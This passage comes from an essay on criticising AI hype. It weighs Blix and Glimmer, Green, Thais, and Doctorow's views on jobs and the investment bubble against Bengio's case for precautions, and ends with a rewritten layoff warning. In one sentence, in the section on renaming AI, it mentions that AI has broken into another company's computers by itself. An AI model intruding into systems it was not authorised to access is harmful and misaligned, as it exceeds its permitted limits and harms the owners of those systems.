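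Critics who look back at failed predictions about AI should consider whether enforcement helped prevent the harm. Few deepfakes deceived voters in 2024, but the $6 million fine and the criminal charges over the fake Biden call may have discouraged imitators. Comparing places that enforce laws against such deception with places that don't could help test this.

Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the harm. People who use this defence should be able to name the precaution, show that somebody took it, and explain how it prevented the harm. The defence doesn't work for the 2023 pause letter, because the leading companies did not pause. The letter hasn't failed as a forecast either, since it gave no date for a catastrophe. Extinction warnings are also harder to test than warnings about the Year 2000 problem. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward to see what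 would happen, but no comparable test can show what a superintelligent system would do. People who warn of extinction can at least say in advance which precautions would lower their estimate of the danger, so that both sides can't count a decade without catastrophe as proof.

### Is exaggeration the wrong target?

Another objection is that critics waste their effort by focusing on false advertising. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer argue that most of AI's harms would remain even if its sellers told the truth, because the main problem is its usefulness for propaganda, political repression and lowering wages.

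Their example of repression is an American government programme called "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to search social media and cancel the visas of non-citizens whose opinions conflict with foreign policy. Blix and Glimmer think the government wants more deportations and less dissent, and that the software's reach matters more for this than its accuracy. The software surely flags some people by mistake, but mistakes may even help the government, because people who can't tell who will be next have more reason to keep quiet. Officials can also blame the algorithm, and Doctorow calls AI used in this way an "accountability sink" in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*.

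The argument about wages is similar. The claim that AI will replace office workers may sound like an advertisement to investors and employers, but it sounds like a threat to the workers. The threat can hold wages down even if the software is mediocre, since employers often accept lower quality at a lower price. Blix and Glimmer compare this to IKEA furniture, which sells very well even though much of it doesn't survive a house move.

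They are right that a false boast can accompany a real harm, and that refuting the boast leaves the harm in place. They also agree that correcting false claims "is and remains important". But a threat to replace someone works better if that person believes it, so a union negotiator has to know what the software can do. If it gets one invoice in five wrong, the negotiator can challenge the threat. If it gets nearly all of them right, the negotiator had better discuss retraining and severance pay.

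Blix and Glimmer also make claims about capability. They write that AI is "inherently unsuited to ever distinguish bullshit from non-bullshit", because a model handles only words and pixels and never compares them with the world. The claim describes a chatbot answering from memory much better than it describes an agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the mistake. Agents still make things up, but they have some means of checking their work.

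Some critics of hype do more than debunk it. According to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), the last chapter of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* starts with how to recognise hype and goes on to rules for governing AI and ways of refusing to use it.

#### Literacy or contestation

Green, with Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang, goes further than Blix and Glimmer. They think that hype's main effect is to entrench the AI industry, so they prefer "contestation" to teaching people how AI works. Contestation includes attacking the legitimacy of those who spread hype. They offer tactics drawn from existing movements.

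Thais calls technical literacy perhaps the most useful tool against AI hype, because it lets everyone hold developers accountable and question their promises. Luccioni and LaCroix also want literacy, along with changes to regulation, accountability for institutions and a public say in decisions.

Evidence from past campaigns partly supports each side. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines cases in which people challenged AI systems and the institutions that used them. It warns that a campaign confined to technical arguments may end up arguing on the institution's terms, as Green's view would suggest. But institutions often first deny that any harm occurred or obscure who was responsible, so campaigners have to document both the system's effects and the people behind it, which takes the sort of knowledge that Thais wants to spread. Even when campaigners win, institutions often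 delay the changes that a court or regulator has ordered, or make only some of them.

Attacking people's credibility is also risky when some of what they say is true. If the public learns to ignore everything AI companies say, it will also ignore their accurate reports of security flaws. A campaign can avoid this by challenging the companies' right to make decisions for everyone else, because that objection doesn't depend on whether their forecasts are right. Someone could believe all of Anthropic's announcements and still think that Anthropic shouldn't decide how much risk everyone else takes.

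*Research as Resistance* (2025) suggests two smaller tactics that suit both camps. Critics can break "AI" down into the components a product contains, and they can rename it. "Software that ranks job applicants by their word choice" is easier to question than "AI hiring". But a new name can also mislead, by understating what the technology can do. In the Salon interview, Doctorow compares AI to a plugin for a word processor, but AI has broken into another company's computers by itself, which no plugin has done.

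### Doctorow on AI and jobs

Doctorow, who has thought more than most critics about how criticism can help the people it attacks, gave a talk in December 2025 on how to criticise AI. The University of Washington's announcement, *Neuroscience, AI, and Society* (2025), summarises his main point: AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss to replace you with an AI that fails to do it. Critics help the salesman when they confuse his ability to convince your boss with AI's ability to do your job.

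In the talk, Doctorow also describes what he thinks investors are buying. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, AI companies promise that when your boss replaces you with AI, he will keep half of your salary and pay them the other half. Doctorow says companies tell such stories because investors pay more for shares in a growing company, since a share is a claim on future earnings. A company that already dominates its market has little room to grow there, so it needs to promise growth in a new one. He also tells Jacobin that finance likes AI because it seems to let people with money do without people who have expertise.

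Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, tells critics to aim at the "material basis" of the investment bubble, the claim that AI can do people's jobs, and to burst the bubble as soon as possible, before it grows. He also asks them not to call AI uniquely evil. In the Salon interview, he imagines Sam Altman asking Gulf investors for money and telling them to listen to his critics, who say he is doing something extraordinary. Doctorow makes the same complaint about people who believe Facebook can control minds.

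Doctorow's imaginary sales meeting is a good way to think about who a statement reaches. Someone who writes that AI will soon make accountants obsolete should expect an accountant's employer to read it. But Doctorow doesn't show that any investor has paid more because of what a critic wrote.

The advice also depends on a capability claim that is too broad. "AI can't do your job" was always truer of some jobs than others, and AI now does most of the coding at Anthropic. Other work has proved harder, and most jobs include many tasks, some of which AI does better than others. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow treats the question of whether AI can do your job as fruitless, but his own forecast depends on the answer. He expects that when the bubble bursts, the companies will shut down their unprofitable models and nobody will be left to do the work. If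 the models do the work well, employers will have a strong reason to keep paying for them, or to run freely available models on their own computers.

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, the technologist Daniel Miessler (2025) says that Doctorow misunderstands where AI is going and so gives people the worst possible guidance. That is too harsh, since workers need to organise whether the AI that replaces them works well or badly. But a translator who expects to be rehired after the crash will make different plans from one who doesn't.

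Doctorow's financial forecast has had mixed results so far. He wrote in September 2025 that AI companies "can't be profitable". Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had made an operating profit in the second quarter of the year and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The profitable quarter refutes "can't", but it doesn't show that the industry will ever earn back what it has spent. A crash wouldn't settle what AI can do, either. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet later did much of what they had hoped.

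#### Bengio's reply

Doctorow is more dismissive of extinction warnings. He calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". In April 2026 he discussed the subject with Yoshua Bengio before an audience in Montreal. According to his blog post about the evening, *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Doctorow, 2026), Bengio replied several times that if AI might become superhuman and do terrible things, it would be wildly irresponsible not to take precautions.

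Doctorow compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little. He objects that nobody can tell when the bet is lost. People have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build superintelligence, Altman wants trillions more, and Elon Musk talks of surrounding the sun with solar collectors. If that failed too, someone could still propose a larger project.

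This is a funny and fair objection to investors, but it doesn't answer Bengio, who was arguing for precautions against superintelligence, not for spending more to build it. A person who thinks the trillions will probably be wasted can still want rules in case they aren't. Pascal's argument works for any probability above zero because the reward is infinite. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, or even 1%, doesn't need infinite stakes to justify precautions, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Doctorow would have to argue that the probability is far lower, and his reason, that current techniques won't lead to intelligence, is another forecast that progress will stall.

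Bengio wants AI to be a "digital public good", open to inspection and safe. Doctorow wants public alternatives to American technology companies, which he considers artificial life forms already out of control. He ends the post by proposing that they build such public goods together now, and promises to help fight the "evil god" if it still threatens them afterwards. People who fear extinction from AI could accept much of this, because weaker companies would find it harder to ignore safety rules. But they may not be able to accept the order, because if Bengio is right about how fast AI is improving, there may not be time to defeat the corporations first.

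### Rewriting a warning

A critic can keep a warning alarming without inflating it. The introduction to Doctorow's Salon interview describes large American companies as "riding a tsunami of layoffs as bosses replace their workers with chatbots". It gives no number and doesn't say who established that chatbots were the cause. It also leaves open whether the chatbots can do the work, which is the distinction that Doctorow asks critics to make. A more careful version might read:

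American employers have blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts this year, though some may be using it as an excuse. AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic, but OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them. If employers accept more mistakes in return for lower costs, and no contract or law stops them, many more people could lose their jobs, including people whose work AI does badly.

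The number lets readers judge the scale of the layoffs. American employers usually lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month, so 100,000 in a year is serious for those affected but not yet a tsunami. Naming the employers as the source shows readers who is making the claim. The evidence about AI's abilities includes a success and a failure, both from companies with an interest in the answer. A reporter with more space would add tests by outsiders.

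The condition at the end is the most useful part because it shows what people could change. A union can negotiate limits on replacing staff, and a legislature can make employers liable for their software's mistakes. Neither has to wait for agreement on how powerful AI will become. A salesman could still quote the line about Anthropic's code, but the line is accurate, and he would have to leave out the rest of the sentence.
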